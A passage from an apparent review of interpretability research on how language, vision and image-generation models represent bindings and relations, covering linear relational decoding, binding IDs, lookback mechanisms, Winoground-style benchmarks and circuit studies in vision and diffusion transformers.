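Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, ran a test similar to the proposed search for echo features. They fitted the same kind of formula to six models' representations of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They then calculated linear probes for the subject, verb and object from the fitted formula, without training them. The subject and object probes for "actor" used the same filler vector and differed only in the role. The calculated probes largely matched the accuracy of probes trained separately for each position.

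We would expect this if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" were versions of one concept, connected by a transformation that also works for "chef" and "linguist". But the fitted formula could again have stored each pair separately. Zhang and McCoy report that the formula extended to unseen pairs in an exploratory experiment, which makes shared fillers more likely.

They also calculated whole sparse autoencoders from the formula, with one latent for each word in each position. These accounted for 92 to 99% of the variance in the representations. The researchers then trained ordinary sparse autoencoders without labels and measured how often a latent was more active on sentences with a given word in a given position than on other sentences. On average, this happened 73 to 98% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 95 to nearly 100% for the calculated autoencoders.

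The scores do not show whether the ordinary sparse autoencoders found echoes. If the occupations are sampled evenly, "actor" is the object in only about one in 77 of the sentences where it is not the subject. A latent that responded to "actor" in either position would therefore score about 99% on "actor as subject". A better test would swap the subject and object in each sentence and check whether the same latent responds to both versions.

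The proposed experiment with artificial representations must search for a known binding scheme. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial sums of up to 100 features in 50 dimensions, but deliberately included no rule for combining the features. Its setup could be the control for an experiment that adds Ay to x and counts how many latents each concept receives.

### The argument that thought needs structure

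The binding problem is part of an older dispute about whether neural networks could model the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) defended the view that thinking uses symbols that combine into structured wholes. Much of the debate since has been about systematicity, which *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* describes as roughly the idea that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

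A mind that builds the thought "John loves Mary" from symbols for "John", "loves" and "Mary" can rearrange them to think "Mary loves John". Symbols therefore easily explain systematicity, the fact that the ability to think one of these thoughts comes with the ability to think the other. A network with a separate vector for each complete thought could have one for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: if networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing a system of symbols, they are not an alternative to symbols.

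Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument wrongly assumes that networks have no structured representations, which several researchers had already tried to build. Tensor products are one such attempt, and the worked example shows that plain vectors can represent who loves whom. But the challenge was to explain why minds are systematic, and showing that a network can be built to be systematic does not explain why it would be. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether the models proposed by then, including Smolensky's, met the challenge.

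McCoy and colleagues defend a position that Smolensky proposed in 1988, between the two sides of the dilemma. They hold that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly. Unlike the earlier models, their letter networks learned the tensor-product structure in training, without anyone designing it in.

Their evidence for "approximately" comes from language models. When they edited the fillers and roles in the representations of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, its answers changed as predicted about 90% of the time. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the model's representation of the final full stop. It reproduced 71% of the sentences exactly from the model's own vectors, but 96% from vectors calculated with the fitted formula. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model contains a noisy version of the formula's structure. But the comparison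 favours the formula, because its vectors are calculated from the correct words and positions, some of which the model's own vectors may have lost.

Even so, systematic representations may not lead to systematic behaviour. The letter networks had been trained on examples with C in third place, and only the formula was fitted without them. The experiment therefore shows that the networks represent familiar combinations systematically, but it doesn't test whether they can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues cite a study in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may learn systematic representations only of the combinations it was trained on. If so, a network could represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" with the same parts and still fail on a name that appeared in only one role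 during training.

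## How language models store facts and track who has what

A language model can complete "The capital of France is" because training has stored the fact in its weights. If a prompt says that Ann has the key and Bob has the map, the weights contain nothing about this Ann or Bob, so the model has to bind each person to an object as it reads and keep those pairings in its representations. Researchers study these two abilities with different experiments, and findings about stored facts may not hold for facts given in a prompt.

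### Stored facts as linear maps

When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers add information about Miles Davis to the representation of his name. Later layers turn this vector, s, into the vector o from which the model predicts "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated this step with the formula that Sakata and colleagues later adapted for hierarchies:

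o ≈ Ws + b.

The matrix W and the vector b stay the same for every musician.

The formula comes from replacing a curve with a straight line. Suppose representations were single numbers and the model computed o = s². At s = 3, the output is 9 and the slope is 6, so near that point o ≈ 6s − 9. The line gives 9.6 at s = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61, but 21 at s = 5, where the true value is 25. In a real model, the matrix W takes the place of the slope. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b at eight examples of a relation and averaged them. The averaged slopes were too shallow, so they multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for the language model GPT-J).

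They then applied the formula to new subjects and checked whether it predicted the same next word as the full model. The tests covered 47 relations, including facts about people and places, common sense, word forms and stereotypes. They used only subjects for which the model gave the right answer. The formula matched the model more than 60% of the time for 48% of the relations. The table gives some results for GPT-J.

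| Relation | Different answers in the data | Formula matches the model | Edits that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Largest city of a country | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person's mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
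| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, so missing knowledge does not explain the formula's failure there. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model cannot encode so many possible names linearly in a single layer, but the number of answers does not fully explain the results. The formula matched the model for 93% of adjective superlatives, which have 79 answers, and for 15% of Pokémon evolutions, which have 44.

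The last column of the table comes from running the formula in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers took the output vector o′ for a guitarist and calculated how s would have to change to produce it:

Δs = W†(o′ − o),

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. In the one-number example, raising the output from 9 to 12 takes a change of 3/6 = 0.5, and 3.5² is 12.25, close to the target. Adding Δs to the subject's representation produced the intended answer 81% of the time on average, while the formula matched the model only 59% of the time. The comparison favours the edits, because the researchers chose the layer for each relation that made the edits work best. Even so, the edits show that the model uses the directions in W.

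The edits do not show that the model can answer the question in reverse. Making the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar takes a small change for one known subject, whereas naming a guitarist requires choosing among many subjects that share that answer.

The formula can also recover facts that don't reach the model's output. When a prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J almost always repeated it. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model gave the true answer 2% of the time, while applying the relation's formula to the subject's representation gave it 54% of the time.

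### Why some relations are linear

Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that the formula fits better when the subject and the object often appear together in the training text, which explains part of the variation between relations. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) counted these joint appearances in the training text of the open model OLMo 3 7B. Over 28 relations, the counts had a rank correlation of 0.46 with how well the formula fitted. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.) The frequency of the object alone had a higher correlation, 0.57.

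Rohweder and colleagues propose that the formula works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's representation. To measure this without using the relation, they calculated average slopes from the neutral prompt "{} is known for". For a subject such as France, they filled the gap with other countries. They applied the slopes to the difference between France's representation and those of the other countries to rank every word in the vocabulary, then checked how high the model's answer to the real question, such as "Paris", ranked. This score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the fit of the formula, or 0.78 after adjusting for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer words are.

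In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In some of them, a cruder method that applied the model's output weights directly to the subject's vector predicted the fit better. These results still suggest that much depends on what the subject's representation contains, but they give no reason to prefer the neutral prompt for measuring it.

In another experiment, Rohweder and colleagues tested what each part of the formula contributes. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and combined b from the formula for capitals with Ws from the formula for largest cities. They did the same with the sports and positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave.

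| b taken from | Subjects | With Ws from the same relation | With Ws from the paired relation | With Ws from the neutral prompt | With no Ws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With b from "capital", the formula produced as many capitals when Ws came from "largest city" as when it came from "capital". b seems to specify the relation to complete, and Ws seems to supply what the model associates with the subject. But the paired relations are very similar and the samples are small, so the result may not extend to a pair like "capital" and "currency".

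Prominence does not fully explain how well the formula fits each relation. The formulas for a person's father and mother fitted worse than their scores predicted, and the one for the gender of a name fitted better. When the subject's vector contains little information about the answer, a formula can still be right if there are only two possible answers, but it rarely is if there are hundreds of nearly unique ones.

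The scoring is also noisy because both research groups compared only the first token of each answer. For the university a person attended, OLMo's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula that always produced "University" would match it for all 54. The model may also retrieve information about the wrong subject. For an actor called Rolf Thommessen, the top-ranked token was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing.

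It is less clear how much linearity depends on the model. Rohweder and colleagues cite Marconato and colleagues (2025), who showed that, under suitable conditions, if one model has this linearity for a given relation, so does every model with identical predictions. They also cite Valer and colleagues (2026), who found that linearity varies between models, layers and phrasings of the relation. These results are compatible because separately trained models do not make identical predictions. Hernandez and colleagues tried four ways of asking for a capital, and the match stayed between 84 and 87%, so the effect of phrasing may depend on the relation or the measure.

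### Tags for facts in a prompt

To answer some questions, a language model must combine a fact it learned in training with one given in the prompt. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B a prompt saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The model had learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it could get the fact that Bob lives in Thailand's capital only from the prompt.

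Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each representation. The k-th person and the k-th country then have the representations

f(person) + pₖ and g(country) + cₖ,

where the tags pₖ and cₖ depend on the pair's number and not on who or what is in it. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. This resembles the shared tags among the general schemes for binding.

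Suppose that France is (4, 0), Thailand is (7, 0), and the tags for countries are (0, 1) in the first pair and (0, 2) in the second. With France in the first pair and Thailand in the second, their tagged vectors are (4, 1) and (7, 2). Adding (0, 1) to France and subtracting it from Thailand gives (4, 2) and (7, 1). The countries have exchanged tags, so Alice should now match Thailand.

The researchers made this swap in the real model. They couldn't measure the tags themselves, but they estimated the difference between two tags by averaging over 500 samples, which cancelled out the differences between individual countries. They scored the answers against the original prompt, after correcting for the model's general preference for some answers.

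| Tags swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

After the swap, accuracy fell almost to zero because the model consistently gave each person the other's city. If the swap had only made the answers random, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

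The tags also work across topics. With three pairs of people and countries, the model answered 88% of questions correctly when the researchers removed the differences between tags and then restored them. It answered 80% correctly with tags from sentences about who likes which fruit, 71% with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, and 31% with random vectors. The model guessed when two tags lay close together, even if both came from the region that normal tags occupy.

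Models can also bind without tags. In a multiple-choice task where each option had a letter, the model Tulu-13B stored the letter directly in its representation of the option's text. Copying in the representation of the end of that text from another prompt, where the same option had a different letter, changed the answer almost every time, even though the words were identical.

### Looking back for the answer

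A model can use matching tags only if it can get from one to the other. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this step in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using stories with two characters, two containers and two drinks. For example, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla might fill a cup with coffee, and the model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

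Their explanation uses tags that record whether a character, container or drink came first or second in the story. At the word "beer", the model stores the drink's tag along with those of Bob and the bottle. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their tags reach the end of the prompt. Attention compares these copies, called pointers, with the ones stored at each drink, called addresses. When they match, attention retrieves the tag "first drink", and another attention step uses that tag to fetch the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. They suggest that models learn it because the story comes before the question, so it helps to store information where it can be retrieved later.

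The researchers think the tag travels separately from the word, based on an intervention on Llama-3-70B. In the original story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. The researchers replaced the representation of the prompt's last token with the one from another story, in which tea came first and was the correct answer. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. We would expect "beer" if the vector copied at those layers contained "first drink" but not yet "tea".

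The researchers used 80 pairs of stories, and the model could correctly answer questions about all of them without an intervention, so the results explain its successes but not its mistakes. With only two items of each type, the experiment also can't show whether the order tags remain distinct in a longer list.

### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 3 to 20 groups and found that order alone no longer explains retrieval when the lists are long. They distinguish three signals that a model could use:

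- The positional signal identifies a group by its place in the list, such as "second".
- The lexical signal identifies a group by the word in the question, such as "Ann".
- The reflexive signal is a pointer to the answer word itself.

The reflexive signal is useful because language models can only attend to earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it can't store "tea" in the representation of "Tim". Instead, it can store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and follow that pointer later to answer "Who loves tea?"

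In a normal prompt, all three signals lead to the same word. To separate them, the researchers copied the last token's representation from one prompt into another with the same words in different groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

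In the other prompt, the question is about Ann, who is in the second group, and the answer is pie. In the original list, the second group contains jam, Ann goes with ale, and pie is in the third group. After the intervention, an answer of "jam" therefore indicates the positional signal, "ale" the lexical one, and "pie" the reflexive one.

With 20 groups, the small model Gemma-2-2B relied almost exclusively on the positional signal near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, that signal accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The model relied heavily there on the lexical and reflexive signals, which pick out a single group. The lexical signal mattered most when the answer was the last item in a group, and the reflexive signal when it was the first.

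As the researchers lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20, the positional signal gradually weakened in the middle, and linear probes became less accurate at telling the middle positions apart. Earlier studies used only two or three groups and could explain retrieval by position alone. The general pattern was the same in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the pattern in a formula that gives each group i a score:

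score(i) = bell curve centred on the positional group + bonus if i is the lexical group + bonus if i is the reflexive group.

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle, and the sizes of the bonuses depend on where the lexical and reflexive groups are. The formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's, where 1 means identical. A formula that put all the probability on the positional group scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely.

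To confirm that the reflexive signal is a pointer to the answer and not the answer itself, the researchers used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", was missing from the original list. They copied the last token's representation from this prompt into the original one. Copying it just before the model retrieved its answer did not make the model say "cod", because the original list had no "cod" to point to. The model did say "cod" when they copied the representation one layer later.

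These results are compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving words within the text barely changes the answers. Their intervention changed the positions that attention used but left the tags unchanged, and a tag can itself record that a pair came second. They also found that the model confuses tags that lie close together, which may help explain why position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list.

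The percentages show which signal determines the answer when an intervention makes the signals disagree. They are not error rates on ordinary questions. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with either of the others, Gemma consistently chose the item both signals indicated. An imprecise positional signal is therefore harmless as long as another signal is strong. But adding about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups weakened the lexical signal and almost eliminated the positional signal in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this may be why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

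### Order, three participants and relations between relations

In most of these tasks, each role takes a different kind of word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues draw people from one list and foods from another, so in "Ann loves pie," the model never has to work out which one loves the other. Feng and Steinhardt's tags differ between people and countries, and could mark roles, but the model can already tell people from countries by the words themselves.

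Relations between two people are a better test, and Zhang and McCoy could use probes to identify who sees whom in sentences about actors and chefs. Prakash and colleagues added such a relation to their stories, stating that Bob could observe Carla but she could not observe him. They report that the model creates another tag for the observer-observed pair and, when the question is about the observer, uses it to retrieve what the observed character did. This is evidence that a model can track the direction of a relation in a prompt, although only between two characters.

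The stored relations "father of" and "mother of" also connect people in a fixed order, and the linear formula fits them badly. The order may not be the reason, because these relations also have more possible answers than any others in the table.

Researchers have tested relations among three items, but a model could often pass these tests by tracking only pairs. Feng and Steinhardt used sentences about a person, a country and a hobby, and swapping tags again reversed nearly all the answers. In each test, however, one of the three items was the same for everyone. If Carol and Samuel are both from Italy, the model can ignore Italy and match hobbies to names. Nine of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' ten tasks have three items per group, such as a musician, a style and an instrument, but no item appears in two groups, so either of the two items in the question is enough to identify the right group.

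The stories about beliefs are harder to solve with a single clue. When neither character knows what the other did, the model should say that Bob knows what is in his own bottle but not what is in Carla's cup, so it has to use both the character and the container. A larger test could use an illustrative list from Feng and Steinhardt, in which Carol from Italy, Samuel from Italy, Carol from Japan and Samuel from Japan all have different hobbies. The model would then need both the name and the country to find the hobby.

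Relations can also take other relations as participants, as in "Ann thinks that Bob trusts Carl". Beliefs about drinks come close to this, but a model could answer those questions by copying what Carla did into the information it holds about Bob, without representing a link between Bob and a fact. Feng and Steinhardt tested a chain of relations from a person to a country, from the country to its capital, and from the capital to a favourite colour. LLaMA-65B answered 73 to 79% of these questions correctly, and swapping one set of tags reduced this to between 24 and 28%. A chain is still simpler than a nested relation, because each step starts from a single thing. Hernandez and colleagues list logical inference and reasoning over several steps among the types of relation they did not test.

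A more direct experiment would compare "Ann thinks that Bob trusts Carl" with "Bob thinks that Ann trusts Carl", which contains the same words. Researchers could swap the tags of Bob and Carl in the first sentence and check whether the model now answers that Carl trusts Bob, but still treats this as Ann's belief.

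## How vision and image models handle relations between objects

A sentence expresses a relation partly through word order, while a picture shows it through where things are and what they are doing. Models that match captions to pictures, or generate pictures from captions, have to connect the two. Three studies from 2022 found that leading models could often tell which things a caption mentioned but not which one did what to the other. Some later models do much better, and researchers have traced how small networks compare two objects or place one above another.

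### The tests of 2022

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 sets of two images and two captions. The two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores every pairing of image and caption, and it passes a set only if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of sets. People passed 85.5%, the best model passed 14.5%, and CLIP passed 8%. A model can do worse than chance if its errors are systematic. For example, a model that scores the same image higher for both captions fails every set.

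Winoground is small, and some of its captions test other abilities, such as seeing that "it starts with Z and ends with A" describes a zebra. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for relations alone, with almost 24,000 cases. Each case has one picture and two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so guessing gives 50%. CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. BLIP, a newer model, scored 66% and 56%, and it gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

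Attributes were easier for some models. When the captions swapped attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door", BLIP scored 88%, but CLIP scored only 62%. So BLIP could usually match attributes to the right objects and still confuse the roles of the objects in a relation. The low scores on relations are more informative than high scores would have been, because a model could choose the right caption without using the image if the alternative was implausible, such as grass eating a horse.

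Standard tests had missed the problem because they require a model to find a picture's caption in a large collection, and recognizing the objects, such as a horse and some grass, is usually enough to do that. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions, most models did only slightly worse. CLIP's training has the same weakness. It rewards the model for matching each picture with its own caption among a batch of others, and the batch rarely includes a second caption with the same words in a different order. When the researchers added such captions to the batches, along with very similar pictures, the scores improved considerably.

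Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, tested the image generator DALL-E 2 on 75 prompts. The prompts combined 15 relations, such as "on", "under", "pushing" and "helping", with 12 objects and agents, including a teacup, a monkey and an iguana. They generated 18 images for each prompt, and on average the 169 participants accepted 22% of the images as matching the prompt. The rate depended heavily on what the relation connected. It was 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 also drew a spoon in a cup easily but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman infer that its successes came largely from familiar pairings in the training images.

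### Newer models on the same tests

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, measured a Winoground score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, a language model from April 2025 that also accepts images. Models like CLIP, which turn the image and the caption into one vector each and then compare the vectors, have hardly improved. The same study gives 10.25% for SigLIP, and *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 10.75% for its successor, SigLIP 2, and 13.25% for a larger version. *BEiTScore* (2026) describes an efficient model that processes the image and caption together and reports that it scores higher than the best models in the original Winoground study.

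Zhu and colleagues also argue that the scoring rule hides some of what models can do. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Image 2 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The model rates image 1 higher for both captions, so it fails the set. But the correct pairs add up to 0.58 and the incorrect ones to 0.56, so it would pass if it had to assign each caption to a different image. Under this rule, SigLIP's score rises from 10.25% to 67% and GPT-4.1's from 69.75% to 91%.

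Guessing now gives 50%, however, so 67% is closer to guessing than to a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues call GPT-4.1's 91% the first result above human performance, but the people took a harder test. They saw one image and one caption at a time, so they couldn't use the fact that each caption belongs to a different image. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do much better if they could see a whole set at once. On the original rule, GPT-4.1 remained about 16 points below the human score.

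Image generators improved too. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave DALL-E 3, a 2023 generator, the same 75 prompts, a third of them slightly changed. For "on", "in" and "near", participants accepted more than 80% of its images on average, compared with less than 40% of DALL-E 2's.

DALL-E 3 did significantly worse when the roles in a prompt were reversed, for example from a tiger chasing a rabbit to a rabbit chasing a tiger. The drop was large for "chasing", "on" and "in", and almost absent for "near" and "touching", which are symmetric. Fu and colleagues suggest that the reversed scenes were rare in the training data. To check this, they used a language model to estimate how plausible each prompt was, but the estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's judgements. By this measure at least, rarity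 explains little of the difference between images. Most prompts that combined two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder", also gave poor results.

These scores are for DALL-E 3 and GPT-4.1, and newer models may do better. The scores don't show whether a model that succeeds has represented the relation or has only learned which arrangements are common. Researchers have studied that question in smaller networks.

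### How a vision transformer compares two objects

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studies one of the simplest relations, whether two objects are the same. In the first task, images showed two small objects on a white background, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The network had to answer "same" only if both shape and colour matched. In a harder task, the network saw two pairs and had to judge whether they had the same relation. For instance, a pair of red circles matches a pair of blue squares because both pairs consist of identical objects. The researchers fine-tuned five vision transformers, pretrained on large image collections, on these tasks and trained a sixth from scratch.

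In the first half of the 12 layers in CLIP's vision transformer, the four patches covering each object attended mainly to each other. Attention between the two objects in an image peaked around layer 6. When an image contained two pairs of objects, attention moved from within objects to within pairs and then to between pairs. Lepori and colleagues call the early part of this process the perceptual stage and the later part the relational stage.

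To find out what the perceptual stage produces, the researchers looked for separate parts of an object's representation that stood for colour and shape. If an image contains a red circle and a blue circle, replacing the colour part of the blue circle's representation with that of a red object should make the network answer "same". In the early layers, the researchers could change either colour or shape this way without disturbing the other. From layer 5 onwards, these replacements stopped working, presumably because the network had already compared the objects.

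The researchers then tested whether the comparison works for any vector. They gave both objects an identical colour vector that the network had never computed from an image. If the comparison were fully general, the network would always output "same". It usually did so when the new vector was the sum of two real colour vectors, less reliably when it was a blend of two, and never when it was random. The network has therefore not simply memorised which objects match, but its comparison works only for vectors that resemble those of real colours.

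In the task with two pairs, a linear probe could detect whether the objects in a pair matched, whatever their shapes and colours. When the researchers added the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair at layer 5, the network treated the pair as different. So at that layer, a relation between objects had its own concept direction. In later layers the probe was just as accurate, but adding the direction no longer changed the answer reliably. As in the counting experiment, the probe detected information that the network apparently no longer used.

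Sameness is convenient to represent as a direction because it is symmetric. The direction doesn't have to encode which object comes first, as a direction for "above" would.

### Grouping patches into objects

Before a network can compare two objects, it has to bind the patches of each object together. CLIP's attention pattern suggests that this happens in the early layers. Half of the images Lepori and colleagues used to measure attention showed two identical objects. In those images, a head that only linked patches of the same colour would have attended to both objects, but the early heads mostly didn't.

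But these heads may only have linked neighbouring patches. The objects never overlapped, the background was empty, and no patch contained parts of two objects. In a photograph, an object can have several colours, and a neighbouring patch may belong to something else.

The researchers also tested the networks on realistic computer-generated scenes, in which objects stood on a table in a sunlit room and sometimes partly hid each other. CLIP's attention within objects again peaked in layer 3, and its attention between objects peaked in layer 6. This is some evidence that CLIP still groups patches by object when there are textures, shadows and overlap. But attention only shows where information flows. To show that the network marks patches as parts of one object, researchers would have to find that mark in the patches' vectors, change it, and check that the network then assigns a patch to the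 wrong object.

### Failures at either stage

The six networks' scores differed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. For the first two columns below, the networks trained on all 256 combinations of shape and colour. For the last column, they trained on only 32 combinations and were tested on the rest. Guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Network | Images in earlier training | One pair, new drawings | One pair, realistic scenes | Two pairs, unseen combinations |
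|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 48.0% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet classifier | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 53.0% | 84.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 50.9% | 85.2% |
| Masked autoencoder | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 52.4% | 85.3% |
| From scratch | None | 80.5% | 49.9% | 50.0% |

Five networks learned the relation almost perfectly for simple drawings, but only CLIP could apply it to realistic scenes without further training. DINOv2's attention showed two stages even on the realistic scenes, yet its answers there were no better than guessing. Going through both stages is therefore not enough for a network to compare objects across different kinds of images.

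Lepori and colleagues suggest that more pretraining helps a network develop the two stages, which were clearest in CLIP and DINOv2. But the networks also differ in how they were pretrained, so the table doesn't show whether the amount or the method of pretraining is responsible. The networks that kept shape and colour more separate did better on unseen combinations and on entirely new shapes and colours, but this is only a correlation across six networks.

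Experiments on networks trained from scratch give better evidence about what was missing. The researchers added terms to the training objective. One rewarded the network for storing shape and colour in separate parts of its vectors, which targets the perceptual stage. The other rewarded attention for moving from within objects to between them, which targets both stages. With one pair of objects and only 32 combinations in training, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 76% to 86% with the first term and to 92% with the second.

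With two pairs, accuracy on unseen combinations was 54% with the first term alone, 50% with the second alone, and 77% with both. A network can thus fail because it doesn't represent the objects well enough or because it doesn't compare them properly, and on this harder task, fixing only one of these problems helps little. Even with both terms, accuracy was 17 points lower on unseen combinations than on new images of familiar ones, where it was 94%.

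### From the word "above" to a place in the image

An image generator has the opposite task of turning a relation stated in words into positions for two objects. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) traced how small diffusion transformers (diffusion models built from transformer layers) do this. They trained the models on 10,000 images of two shapes, one red and one blue, at random positions on a grey background. Captions such as "red square is above blue circle" gave one of eight directions, including diagonals, and sometimes left out the colours. When the shapes overlapped, the captions said which was in front.

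In the simplest version, each word had a fixed random vector, combined with a code for its place in the sentence. The vectors contained no information about meaning, so the generator had to learn from the images what "above" means.

Words reach the image only through cross-attention, in which every image patch scores every word in the prompt. In one early head, the score of a patch at position p for a relation word r is in effect

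score = (W_q p)·(W_k r),

where W_q and W_k are learned matrices. Suppose that heights run from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and that the score for "above" is twice the height. If the other words together count as one word with a score of 0, a patch at the top gives "above" 88% of its attention, one in the middle 50% and one at the bottom 12%. The result is a gradient across the canvas that is strongest where the first object should go. For "below and to the right", the head's pattern was the sum of a gradient for "below" and one for "right".

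The head then writes a tag into each patch in proportion to its attention. Two layers later, another head, the object head, reads these tags. If the first-named object is a square, patches with a strong tag attend to the word "square", and the square forms there. The relation head is active from the first denoising step, when the image is pure noise, while the object head becomes active around the fourth of 14 steps.

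Wang and colleagues tested this account with interventions. Blocking the relation head's access to relation words reduced the share of images with the correct relation from 67% to 33%, while blocking other heads made almost no difference. Guessing among eight directions would give at most 12.5%, so some information about the relation must still have got through. Blocking the object head's access to shape words reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. In another test, the researchers replaced the image patches with bare position vectors. The object head attended to "square" from the right part of the canvas only when they added the relation head's output.

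The paper describes the generators' accuracy as near-perfect, but in its most detailed evaluation, the main model got the relation right in 84% of images. These statements are compatible because the relation seems to count as correct only when the objects are, and the shapes had their correct colours in 86% of images. When the objects were right, the arrangement was nearly always right too.

Removing the codes for word order left the generator unable to distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square". It then put the right colours on the right shapes in 42% of images, about half as often as before, and the relation was correct in half of those images. This is what we would expect if the generator still placed one object above the other but chose which went on top at random.

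The models learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour goes with which shape, and finally the relation between the objects. Part of this order follows from the scoring, because an image with the wrong objects cannot count as having the right relation. The smallest model never developed a relation head and got the relation right in less than 10% of images.

### Changing the text encoder

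Image generators usually take their conditioning from text models in which each word's vector also reflects the rest of the sentence. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of generator with one of these models, T5, and found a different mechanism. Hiding the relation words from the generator had little effect, but hiding the second shape word reduced the accuracy of shapes, colour pairings and relations by about half. In "square is above circle", the vector for "circle" already encoded that something belongs above it.

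The researchers approximated that vector as a sum of four parts, one each for the second shape, its colour, the first shape and the relation. They could then change the relation by adding and subtracting parts. For "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they subtracted the part for "lower left" from the vector for "square" and added three times the part for "lower right". The circle moved to the lower right of the square, and both shapes kept their colours. A direction can therefore represent an asymmetric relation if it is in the vector for an object with a particular role, here the object named second.

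This arrangement was fragile. The table shows the share of images in which the largest generator of each type got the relation right under small changes in wording. Only the first wording matches the training captions.

| Form of the prompt | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square is above circle | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| Square is above the circle | 86% | 50% | 78% |
| Square above the circle | 84% | 40% | 77% |
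| The square is above the circle | 83% | 53% | 79% |

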